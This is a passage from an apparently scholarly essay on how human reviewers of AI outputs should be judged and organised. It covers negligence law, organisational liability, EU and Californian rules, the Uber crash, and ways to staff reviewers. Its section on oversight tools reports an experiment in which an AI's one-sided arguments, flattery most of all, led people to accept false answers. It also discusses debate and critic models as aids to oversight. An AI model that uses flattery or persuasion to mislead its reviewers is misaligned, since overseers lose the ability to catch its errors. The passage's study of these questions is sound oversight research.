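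Selbst's argument is strong when the question is whether the cardiologist should have known that this prediction was wrong. But she may well know that one prediction in fifty is wrong, which is enough to make some precautions reasonable, such as ordering another test or starting with a low dose and monitoring the patient's liver. The argument is also weaker for outputs that people can check against other information. The letter in which an AI scribe dropped the word "null" contradicted the patient's file, and no hidden pattern was involved. Selbst himself treats the AI in self-driving cars as a special case that people can oversee reliably, though the Uber collision suggests that this is true only when they are watching.

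Htin reaches a similar conclusion through the Hand formula. If a hospital buys a tool because it finds tumours that doctors cannot see, a doctor cannot check its findings with her own senses. The burden of checking then "effectively approaches infinity", so the formula can no longer show that she was negligent. Htin adds that a regulator who demands such checking in effect requires people to breach their duty. He would place more of the duty on deployers and developers.

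The burden of working out whether the output is correct may well be unlimited. But the Hand formula applies to each precaution separately, and others may impose little burden. A reviewer who cannot judge an output can still refuse to approve it or pass it to someone else.

### Refusing and escalating

In the earlier cost example, the expected loss from using the output unchecked is $100. Suppose the reviewer cannot judge the output at all, and using it would save the clinic $60 compared with doing the work by hand. Under the Hand formula she should refuse it, because refusing costs $60 and prevents an expected loss of $100. If using it would save $150, she should approve it, even though she has no idea whether it is right.

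Suppose a specialist could catch 80 per cent of errors for $30. Escalating would prevent $80 of expected loss, so it is worthwhile in both cases. When using the output saves $60, the clinic is still about $10 better off after paying the specialist and bearing the remaining $20 of expected loss. The reviewer's own checking is worthless because she cannot judge the output, but she still has a duty to choose sensibly between approving, refusing and escalating.

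This favours the prudent-person version of the individual standard over honest best effort. It also suggests how an objective standard could still work. A court could ask whether a competent reviewer would have realised that she could not judge the output, and what she would have done next, rather than whether she would have recognised the error. A reviewer who meets that standard may still approve a wrong prediction. The junior doctor who could not read the scan report would fail it, because she did not ask for help.

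Rejecting an AI's advice is not always safe. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that doctors examining patients' gullets with AI help disregarded correct advice and reached the wrong diagnosis in 16 per cent of cases. If a tool finds a tumour that no doctor can see, the patient might die if the finding is ignored. A biopsy would be better than accepting or rejecting the finding outright, because doctors can test it without understanding how the tool reached it.

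Escalation also has a limit. If nobody in the hospital can see the pattern in the heart scans, a senior cardiologist can judge it no better than a junior one. She may, however, know more about the system's record or have the authority to stop using it. The decision is then whether to trust the system, and it makes little sense to repeat it for every patient.

The more serious difficulty is that people have to realise when a question is beyond them. In the last conversation of the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants talked to the AI about a question on which they had little confidence. Their average confidence rose from 21 to 76 per cent, while the share of correct answers fell from 51 to 47 per cent. A sensible reviewer would have asked for help before the conversation, but would probably have seen no need to afterwards.

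A reviewer should decide whether she is able to judge an output before she reads the AI's arguments for it. If she waits until afterwards, she may sincerely believe that she understands the output when she does not. It would be harsh to blame her for this unless somebody had warned her, since people usually rely on feeling convinced to tell whether they have understood something.

### The person or the person with tools?

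Reviewers should be judged by what they could do with the tools that a reasonable reviewer in their place would use. Similarly, a driver with poor eyesight can meet the ordinary standard by wearing glasses, and a nearly blind salesman who fell into a trench lost his case because he had gone out without any aid. If a reviewer has a reliable program for checking drug interactions on her screen and doesn't open it, her ignorance of an interaction is a poor excuse.

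AI tools can make a common standard less harsh. In the knee-scan experiment, clinicians without specialist training were right 79 per cent of the time on their own and 95.5 per cent of the time with AI. The specialists went from 96.5 to 98.2 per cent. The average non-specialist would have fallen far short of a 95 per cent benchmark alone, but could have met it with the AI. The deployer would still need to test people on cases where the tool is wrong, since the remaining differences between reviewers are greatest there.

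Those clinicians used an AI to help them read a scan. A reviewer whose job is to check an AI needs a way to test its output without simply trusting another machine. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this.

With AI critiques, a second model lists possible faults and the reviewer judges them. This is often easier than finding the faults herself, because a critique can cite the sentence in the letter and the line in the file that contradicts it. The reviewer who had never heard of the dangerous drug interaction could look it up once a critique had named it.

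In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. Each model has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, so a false argument should be hard to defend. The debaters can also narrow a large dispute to one small point that the judge can check. Debate works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. If both sides can make an equally convincing case to a judge who does not know the subject, her decision will be no better than chance.

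A reviewer can also split a task into parts she can check. For a company's emissions figure, she might check the year, the row of the table, the unit, and then whether the figure covers the whole company. The results in Beck and colleagues suggest that she would do the first few checks well but still find the last one difficult. But splitting a task increases false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly queries 5 per cent of sound parts, and each output has 20 parts, she will query at least one part in 64 per cent of sound outputs.

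### Do these tools help human judges?

A model that argues for only one side does little to help reviewers catch its errors. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants adopted the AI's answer in 82 per cent of final conversations when it was false and 76 per cent when it was true, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all four experiments, true arguments had an advantage only when participants were already very confident. Flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion. Participants who reported enjoying hard thinking were the best at resisting, which suggests that an AI's arguments are most likely to mislead the reviewers who most need help.

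But explanations can also help people find errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5 per cent right, so they would have done better by copying it. Those who also saw an explanation written by a language model got 72.5 per cent right. They agreed with 89.2 per cent of the AI's correct answers and correctly answered 47.5 per cent of the questions it got wrong. Those who saw explanations written by experts instead got only 55.5 per cent right.

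Participants who saw the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone, but they still accepted more than half of its wrong answers. The two experiments are consistent if explanations help when readers can check the reasoning and nobody has designed it to persuade. A careful reader can spot a bad step in a logic puzzle more easily than a false claim about an unfamiliar drug. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) notes that giving people arguments for and against a claim may reduce over-reliance but does not eliminate it.

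Older experiments on debate had encouraging results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges answered questions about a story they could not read. They were right 84 per cent of the time after hearing two human experts debate, compared with 74 per cent after hearing one expert argue for an answer that could be right or wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters for a similar task. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy, up from 60 per cent without help, and weaker AI judges rose from 48 to 76 per cent.

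The equal gains are weak evidence about human reviewers of different ability, because they come from comparing people with machines. More importantly, these judges lacked information rather than skill. They could have answered the questions easily if they had read the story, and a quotation from it could settle a question. A reviewer reading a proof in a field she never studied already has the whole text, so quoting it to her may not help.

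McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that a model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so their contribution was mostly to recognise false alarms. A deployer that gives reviewers such a critic should measure whether they dismiss the imaginary bugs without dismissing the real ones, which is a different skill from finding bugs.

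## What do organisations owe when they appoint reviewers?

A person injured by an error that a reviewer missed will usually want to sue the organisation that appointed the reviewer, because it is more likely to have the money or insurance to pay. English law offers three ways to do this. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for a wrong that its employee commits at work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. Some organisations also owe a non-delegable duty, which means they remain responsible for certain people's safety whoever does the work. And an organisation can be at fault itself, for instance because it chose an unsuitable reviewer, failed to train her or gave her too much to check.

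Suppose a hospital employs a reviewer to check AI-written letters. She reads one carefully but misses a dangerous drug interaction she has never heard of, which a competent reviewer would have caught. Whether the patient can claim against the hospital depends partly on whether a court judges the reviewer by her own knowledge and ability or by the standard of a competent reviewer.

| Route to the hospital | If the court judges the reviewer by an objective standard | If it judges her by her own ability |
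|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | The claim succeeds | The claim fails |
| Non-delegable duty | The claim succeeds | The claim probably succeeds |
| The hospital's own fault | The claim succeeds only if the hospital was careless | The same |

### Paying for an employee's mistake

Whittaker explains that an AI system is not a legal person, so an employer cannot be vicariously liable for what the system does, only for an employee who acted wrongfully while using it. If a court excuses the reviewer because a prudent person of her ability would also have missed the interaction, she has done no wrong and the hospital is not vicariously liable. The patient loses, although he would have won if a pharmacist had opened his letter instead and made the same mistake. The hospital would also be liable for fewer mistakes if it hired less able reviewers.

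An objective standard solves this problem only for employees. English courts do not usually hold a business vicariously liable for a genuinely independent contractor. The freelance reviewer with some nursing training, whom a clinic pays by the letter, may well be one. If so, the patient who ended up in intensive care after she approved his antibiotic might have no vicarious liability claim against the clinic under either standard.

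### Duties an organisation cannot hand over

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement on AI harms discusses non-delegable duties, which the consultation draft did not mention, according to Mills & Reeve. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) dates the final version to 7 July 2026. In the Taskforce's example, an NHS trust, the public body that runs a hospital, buys an AI diagnostic tool from a company and uses it on patients. Mandagere explains that the trust cannot escape liability for harm to a patient by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has taken on. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce thinks an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

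The trust itself owes the patient competent checking. Giving the job to a beginner does not reduce that duty, so a reviewer's lack of ability should not be a defence.

The position is less clear when nobody was careless. English courts have usually treated a non-delegable duty as a duty to make sure that somebody takes care, rather than a guarantee that nothing will go wrong. On that approach, a patient might lose if a cardiologist approved an AI prediction that no doctor could have recognised as wrong and the developer could not have prevented the error. Mishcon de Reya's account of the statement suggests that he might win.

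Most people harmed by AI outputs cannot rely on a duty of this kind. The Taskforce's examples of those who owe one are hospitals treating patients, employers providing a safe system of work, and people whose operations on a highway endanger its users. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan, or a company that sells faulty AI-written software, would not normally owe one.

A trust that has compensated a patient can try to recover the money from the developer. Clyde & Co advise healthcare providers to put strong indemnities in their contracts with suppliers. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 also lets a party that has paid seek a contribution from others liable for the same damage. The patient may also have a direct claim against the developer. Mandagere reports the Taskforce's view that a developer may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that its system was likely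 to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. This makes sense because the developer may be the only one able to prevent an error that no reviewer could be expected to see.

### The organisation's own carelessness

The patient injured by the freelance reviewer's mistake would probably do best to argue that the clinic itself was careless. A court would compare the clinic with a reasonable clinic. It could ask why someone with some nursing training was approving prescriptions, whether the clinic had tested her, and how long it gave her for each letter. Clyde & Co say that a trust must deploy only appropriate tools and train its clinicians adequately. Mandagere adds that a court may need to ask whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. The clinic could be careless in any of these ways even if the reviewer was not at fault, which is why Browne-Wilkinson could excuse inexperienced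 doctors in *Wilsher* without wanting to leave patients uncompensated.

These claims are harder to win, however. A patient who sues the clinic over an employed reviewer's mistake needs to show that a competent person would have caught the error. If he sues the clinic for its own carelessness, he has to find out how it recruited and trained the reviewer and how many letters it expected her to check in an hour. He must also prove that better arrangements would probably have prevented his injury. As in the cost example, he cannot prove this from the numbers alone if overwork caused only a minority of the clinic's missed errors.

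The Taskforce thinks courts could, in principle, apply a more generous test of causation to AI harms. Under the "material contribution" test, as Mishcon de Reya describe it, a claimant can succeed when several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, even if no one breach was necessary or sufficient to cause it. This might help a patient injured by the combined carelessness of a developer, a clinic and the agency that supplied the reviewer. But it would not help patients whose clinic had overworked its reviewers, because nobody knows whether the overwork contributed to any particular patient's injury.

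Basing liability on what an organisation knew could also discourage it from testing its staff. If a clinic plants ten dangerous drug interactions in a reviewer's test cases and she misses nine, a patient who later sues can use the results as evidence. A clinic that never tests has no such results to disclose. Courts can remove the advantage of not testing by holding clinics responsible for weaknesses that reasonable testing would have revealed. Organisations should therefore be held to an objective standard, even when the reviewer is judged by her own ability.

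### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on organisations before anyone is hurt. Its rules on oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, including tools that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and many medical devices. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the company that provides such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system safely.

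Article 14 concerns what the system allows people to do. A reviewer who accepts a wrong output does not breach Article 14, and the provider may have complied with it fully.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer remains free to organise its own staff and resources. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

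These articles impose duties on the provider and the deployer, and none on the reviewer personally. But what competence is "necessary" depends on the task. Someone who oversees a system for reading scans needs to understand scans, whether she is new or experienced. Article 26(2) therefore sets a role standard, which limits whom the deployer may appoint. If the deployer gives the work to a conscientious beginner who lacks the necessary competence, only the deployer has broken the rule.

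Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The Act covers individual differences most fully in Article 4, on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must consider their staff's knowledge, experience, education and training when deciding how to improve staff understanding of AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty in July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". This change should not excuse a deployer under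 Article 26(2), since a person who does not understand a high-risk system can hardly be competent to oversee it.

Neither article sets a pass mark or a detection rate. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often assume an organisational chart satisfies Article 26(2). A chart may show that a reviewer has authority, but not that she can recognise a faulty output.

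Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. EU lawmakers said that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Until Articles 14 and 26 apply, deployers have only the weaker duty in Article 4.

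Even when the Act applies in full, injured people will mostly depend on national law for compensation. The EU proposed an AI liability directive but later dropped it, as Mishcon de Reya note. National courts may still look to Article 26(2) when deciding what a reasonable deployer would have done. Deployers must keep a high-risk system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months, but an injured person may not sue until years later. A deployer that deletes its logs after six months could lose the best evidence of what its reviewers saw.

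### When does human review count?

Whether California's rules on automated decisions apply depends on the quality of human review. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making when a business makes significant decisions about people. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, must review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

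Kegler Brown explains that if the reviewer does not meet all these conditions, the law treats the decision as made without human involvement. The business then has further duties, such as telling people in advance why it uses the technology, how it works and how they can opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a human reviewer. According to Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*, businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to issue these notices.

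The EU takes the opposite approach. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) reports the European Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high ...". A European company that uses AI to rank job applicants will therefore have to meet the high-risk rules however good its recruiters are, whereas a Californian company can avoid the rules on automated decisions if its recruiters actually make the decisions.

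California's approach gives businesses a reason to appoint capable reviewers, but also a reason to exaggerate what those reviewers do. Suppose a recruiter approves an AI's rankings without having learned what the scores mean. She fails the first condition however hard she tries, so the company owes applicants a notice whether or not she was careless. The same minimum applies to everyone in the role, and the organisation bears the consequences when a reviewer falls short.

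However, California's test does not measure how often the reviewer is right. A reviewer who missed most conceptual errors, like the online workers who checked emissions figures, might still meet its conditions if she understood the output in general terms and examined it properly. The conditions can rule out rubber-stamping, but they protect only weakly against a sincere reviewer who lacks the skill to find important faults.

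### The Uber crash and the moral crumple zone

An organisation can also leave a reviewer to take the blame for failures that were largely its own. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person blamed to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the automated system.

One of Elish's examples is the self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was driving itself at 45 miles an hour at night when Herzberg began pushing her bicycle across the road. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian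 or predicted her path. Fortune (2019) reports that the design did not account for pedestrians outside marked crossings.

The software detected that a crash was imminent too late to avoid it with the braking Uber allowed. Uber had designed the software to leave emergencies to the safety driver, and had switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking. The driver had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

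The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and failure to deal with how people's attention fades when they watch a machine. These conclusions do not settle legal fault, because the NTSB does not assign blame and American law bars its reports as evidence in claims for damages.

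The driver faced much harsher legal consequences than the company. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter soon after the crash, and in 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The NTSB found that the driver's experience and knowledge of the system played no part in the crash, and looking at the road was well within her ability. She would have been at fault under an objective standard and under either version of the individual standard, so she is not a clear example of someone blamed for what she could not control.

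Uber unfairly escaped most of the blame. It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and relied on that person to stay alert while a machine did nearly all the driving. Yet Elish recounts that within days of the crash, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault. Blaming the driver did not justify excusing Uber, because the company had made her the last safeguard.

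The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant fits Elish's idea better. The control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A reviewer is in much the same position if her employer shows her only an AI summary of a patient's file and the summary leaves out the fact that contradicts the letter.

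Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose, which led technicians to repeat the treatment. By the time the press reported these accidents, investigators had traced the fault to the software after months of work. Elish thinks moral crumple zones are more likely to form straight after a well-publicised accident. A reviewer is especially exposed to blame then, because her name is on the approval and the reasons for the AI's mistake may take months to discover.

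### Would reviewers take less care?

If organisations bear more of the responsibility, reviewers may have less reason to concentrate. How serious this problem is depends on which mistakes are excused. A standard that excuses only the mistakes a prudent person of the reviewer's ability would have made gives her no reason to skim, because she is still to blame for skimming. But an employer may be unable to tell careless mistakes from excusable ones, and a careless reviewer may learn to say that the error was too difficult for her.

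Experiments on whether accountability makes people check machines more carefully have had mixed results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flying task with a computer aid that sometimes failed. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. But in *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with.

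Neither experiment tested the threat of a lawsuit or dismissal, and both are much older than today's AI systems. They give some support for holding reviewers accountable for accuracy, but many employers measure something else. The insurance adjusters in Wagner's example answered to managers who scored them on efficiency, so more accountability of that kind would probably have made them check less.

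Holding reviewers accountable also does not give them knowledge they lack. The freelance reviewer would not have recognised the drug interaction even if the clinic had threatened to sue her. Fear of blame might instead have led her to query every letter containing an unfamiliar drug. She would then have caught this error but delayed many sound letters, and the clinic would have needed a pharmacist to answer her queries.

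## How would each standard change the staffing and design of oversight?

A clinic that has to check 200 AI-written letters every day must decide whom to hire, which letters to assign to each reviewer and how long each check should take. If it holds everyone to a fixed benchmark, it can employ only people who meet it, but any of them can check any letter. If it expects each reviewer to do what a prudent person of her ability would do, it can employ a wider range of people, but it has to assess what each reviewer can do and arrange the work to suit.

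### Hiring to a benchmark

With a fixed benchmark, the clinic would test applicants, use seeded errors to check whether reviewers reach the required detection rate, and retrain those who do not. Anyone who still fell short would move to other work. Businesses that buy labels for training AI already do much of this, including on Toloka, a platform where they can pay people for small rating tasks. Toloka's *Quality control* recommends an entrance test, and its *How to check Tolokers* recommends mixing in control tasks, whose answers the business already knows. The business can then remove workers who make too many mistakes and pay the most skilled ones more. Toloka recommends that control tasks make up at least 1 per cent of the work. At 1 per cent, a worker would have to finish 8,600 tasks to meet 86 seeded errors, the number that the clinic in the earlier example needed to tell a reviewer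 who catches 80 per cent of errors from one who catches 90 per cent.

Google has used a milder penalty than removal. Some of its raters' tasks were disguised tests, and a rater who scored too low could work only one hour a day until she improved, according to a report quoted in Boing Boing's *Google order its secretive "raters'" hours cut, so now they're going public* (2017). Raters said they also took unpaid weekly quizzes, which could take a few hours, to keep up with changes in the rules. Raters therefore bore the cost of meeting the benchmark, and the limit on hours gave low scorers less practice.

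Each reader in British breast screening must read at least 5,000 sets of images a year, under the *Guidance on reporting breast images from home*. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) notes that such minimums range from 480 in the United States to 5,000 in Europe. Neither figure would be enough to measure a reader's detection rate well. English figures in *Modeling Radiologists’ Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2024) work out at about 11 cancers per 1,000 examinations, so a reader would see about 57 cancers in 5,000 examinations and five in 480. This is a good reason for the NHS to require readers to take a separate test as well.

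The organisers of this exam, PERFORMS, discourage trainees from taking it because they would "inevitably score poorly". Radiographers training to read mammograms can join another scheme, IMPROVE, which helps them reach a set minimum. For working readers, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* recommends auditing cancers that only one of the two readers spotted. A worrying pattern of misses may lead to retraining.

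A benchmark would probably leave the clinic with fewer, more expensive reviewers. Suppose it requires reviewers to catch 95 per cent of errors in 15 minutes per letter. In the earlier cost example, Ben just passes and Chloe fails. Checking all 200 letters in a 480-minute working day would take six or seven reviewers like Ben, or 13 or 14 like Chloe, who should spend 32 minutes on each letter. Once the harm from missed errors is included, the clinic would do better with reviewers like Ben even if they charged three times as much.

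However, employers may pay extra for degrees rather than accuracy. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate AI answers for Google. Generalists started at $16 an hour, while "super raters" earned $20 or more for the same kind of work, usually because they had a master's degree or a doctorate. Paying for measured accuracy would make more sense if the aim is to catch more errors.

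### Arranging the work around each person

A clinic that applied an individual standard would not have to turn Chloe away. It could give her the letters she is best at and allow her more time for each. It could also tell her to query more of the letters she has doubts about, although such personal thresholds hardly helped in Chan and colleagues' simulation of radiologists. When several people check the same letter, the clinic could give her opinion less weight.

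Weighting matters most when raters disagree. The three raters in the Dawid-Skene example are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. If half of the outputs are faulty, a majority vote would be right 90.2 per cent of the time, barely better than the best rater alone. A weighted vote gives each rater a weight of ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is her accuracy. The weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85, so the two weaker raters can still just outvote the best one. But when they do, they are right only 51 per cent of the time, so it would be sensible to ask somebody else. If the best rater were right 95 per cent of the time, her weight would be 2.94 and she would overrule the other two.

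Facebook has used this approach to moderate content. *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that estimates how well each reviewer recognises each type of content. The system assigns more reviews only when the combined answer is too uncertain. It used up to 20 per cent fewer reviews than majority voting.

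The social network X makes a different kind of allowance in Community Notes, where volunteers rate notes that correct misleading posts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains that the scoring separates a note's helpfulness from each rater's tendencies, so a note scores well if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. This corrects for leanings more than for lack of skill. AI systems now write notes too, and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that they have supported 86 per cent growth in the number of notes shown widely. Human raters still decide which notes appear, so their attention limits how many AI-written notes X can use.

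If the clinic instead sends each letter to the most suitable person, it needs only one review per letter. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, tested this on financial fraud alerts, with an AI classifier and teams of nine simulated analysts, each with a maximum workload. Their method learned which analysts were likely to be right about which alerts, and reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4 per cent on average. It needed only one analyst's past decision on each alert, which is all that most organisations have. But real analysts, unlike simulated ones, might change how they work once they know how the system assigns cases.

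Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested routing with real people at Google DeepMind. An AI rater checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini and was right 87.7 per cent of the time. Individual people were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6 per cent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, and showing them evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3 per cent.

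As the raters became more practised, the evidence stopped helping them, and showing them the AI's own judgements made them perform worse. An arrangement that helps a new reviewer may therefore hold her back a few months later, so a clinic that arranges work around individuals has to keep measuring their performance.

### Ana and 200 letters

The earlier cost example considered one reviewer at a time. Suppose that Ana, the strongest of the five, can review for 480 minutes a day, and the clinic can hire as many reviewers like Chloe as it needs. Each reviewer costs $1 a minute. As before, using a letter unchecked causes an expected loss of $100, and Ana finds errors ten times as fast as Chloe (k is 0.5 for Ana and 0.05 for Chloe). The costs below include reviewers' time and the expected harm from errors they miss.

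| Arrangement | Ana | Reviewers like Chloe | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone spends 15 minutes on a letter | 32 letters, catches 99.9% of errors | 168 letters, catch 53% | $10,940 |
| Everyone catches 95% of errors | 80 letters, 6 minutes each | 120 letters, 60 minutes each | $8,660 |
| Each spends the time that was best in the single-reviewer example | 61 letters, 7.8 minutes each, catches 98% | 139 letters, 32 minutes each, catch 80% | $7,840 |
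| Ana checks everything | 200 letters, 2.4 minutes each, catches 70% | None | $6,500 |
| Best split | 149 letters, 3.2 minutes each, catches 80% | 51 letters, 32 minutes each, catch 80% | $6,120 |

Giving everyone 15 minutes is the most expensive arrangement. It wastes most of Ana's time, and the others have to stop when they have found barely half of the errors.

In the best split, Ana and the other reviewers catch the same share of errors. Ana does as much in one minute as Chloe does in ten, so her 480 minutes are equivalent to 4,800 of Chloe's. Reviewers like Chloe should still stop after about 32 minutes on each letter. Since the letters are all alike, each should get the equivalent of those 32 minutes. Ana can review 149 letters at 3.2 minutes each, and the others review the remaining 51.

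The formula gives the same result. If a minute of a reviewer's time is worth w dollars, she should stop when 100k exp(−kt) falls to w, and she then misses a share w ÷ (100k) of the errors. Chloe's share is 1 ÷ 5, or 20 per cent. Ana's minute is worth $10 because using it elsewhere saves ten of Chloe's minutes, so her share is 10 ÷ 50, also 20 per cent.

Economists call the $10 a shadow price, meaning what a scarce resource is worth rather than what anyone pays for it. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove more generally that when people or AI systems can each take only a fixed share of the cases, the best plan gives each case to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a shadow price for using that person or system.

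The best split therefore requires the same outcome from every reviewer but lets the effort vary by individual. A patient gets the same protection whoever opens his letter, which satisfies the equality argument for an objective standard, but Chloe gets ten times as long to provide it.

It also changes what the clinic should expect of its most able reviewer. Ana should check more letters rather than check each one more thoroughly. Requiring her to catch 98 per cent of errors, as she should when working alone, would raise the daily cost by about $1,720, because slower reviewers would have to check letters she could have checked. This could cause trouble in court, where an injured patient might show that Ana would probably have found the error if she had spent another four minutes on the letter. A judge who considered only what a prudent person of her ability would have done for that patient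 would overlook the other patients whose letters were waiting for her.

### Stakes, fatigue and shared mistakes

Real letters vary in importance. If an error would do ten times as much harm, making the expected loss $1,000, the reviewer should catch 98 per cent of errors. That would take Ana 7.8 minutes and Chloe 78. The required detection rate should therefore depend on the letter, though it need not depend on the reviewer. As long as Ana is ten times as fast on every kind of letter, it makes no difference who takes the important ones. If her advantage varies, Wu and colleagues' result implies that she should take the letters where it is greatest.

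In the earlier example, the cost of each review rose to about $75 if people like Chloe could never recognise 30 per cent of errors. In that case, Ana should check all 200 letters herself, even though she has time to catch only 70 per cent of errors. The others would be worth using only if more than about 250 letters arrived each day.

The calculation also assumes that Ana can work for eight hours without getting tired. If she is half as fast in the afternoon, she can check about 75 letters before lunch and 37 after. The others would then have to check 88 letters instead of 51, and the daily cost would rise to about $7,320.

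A clinic might ask two people to check each letter, but this helps less if they tend to miss the same errors. Gommers and colleagues compared single readers with pairs in three breast screening programmes, counting a cancer as detected by a pair if either reader flagged it. The table's last column shows what a pair of average readers would have achieved if their misses had been independent.

| Country | Cancers flagged by one reader | Flagged by at least one of two | If misses were independent |
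|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 63.0% | 70.3% | 86% |
| England | 78.2% | 83.0% | 95% |
| Norway | 70.2% | 81.6% | 91% |

Some of these cancers were found only between screening rounds, and perhaps nobody could have seen them on the original images. Some second readers may also have known what the first had decided. Still, the gap is large enough that it is dangerous to assume readers' errors are independent. Nguyen and colleagues noticed the same problem at Facebook, where reviewers' mistakes often correlated with the difficulty of the item. In that case, weighted voting has the same weakness as the Dawid-Skene method.

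Screening programmes generally pair readers at random. Gommers and colleagues simulated other arrangements and found that pairing strong readers with weak ones did not significantly increase the share of cancers found, while pairing readers with similar detection rates reduced it. They add that pairing strong readers with weak ones gives more consistent results from one woman to the next, which is a reason to prefer it even if the average stays the same.

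The second reader's skill does matter, however. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a second radiologist raised the share of cancers found from 63.9 to 68.6 per cent. Two breast specialists among the eight radiologists found 25 of the 37 extra cancers. Re-pairing the same reviewers helps much less than adding a more skilled one.

### A mixed rule

The clinic could combine the two designs in one rule. Everyone would have to meet a minimum standard that depended on the role and the stakes, such as catching 80 per cent of errors in ordinary letters. More able reviewers would take more letters or harder ones. Reviewers would have to escalate any letter they could not judge, as Glidewell expected of inexperienced doctors in *Wilsher*. The time allowance would need to vary, because Chloe could not be expected to catch 80 per cent of errors in 15 minutes.

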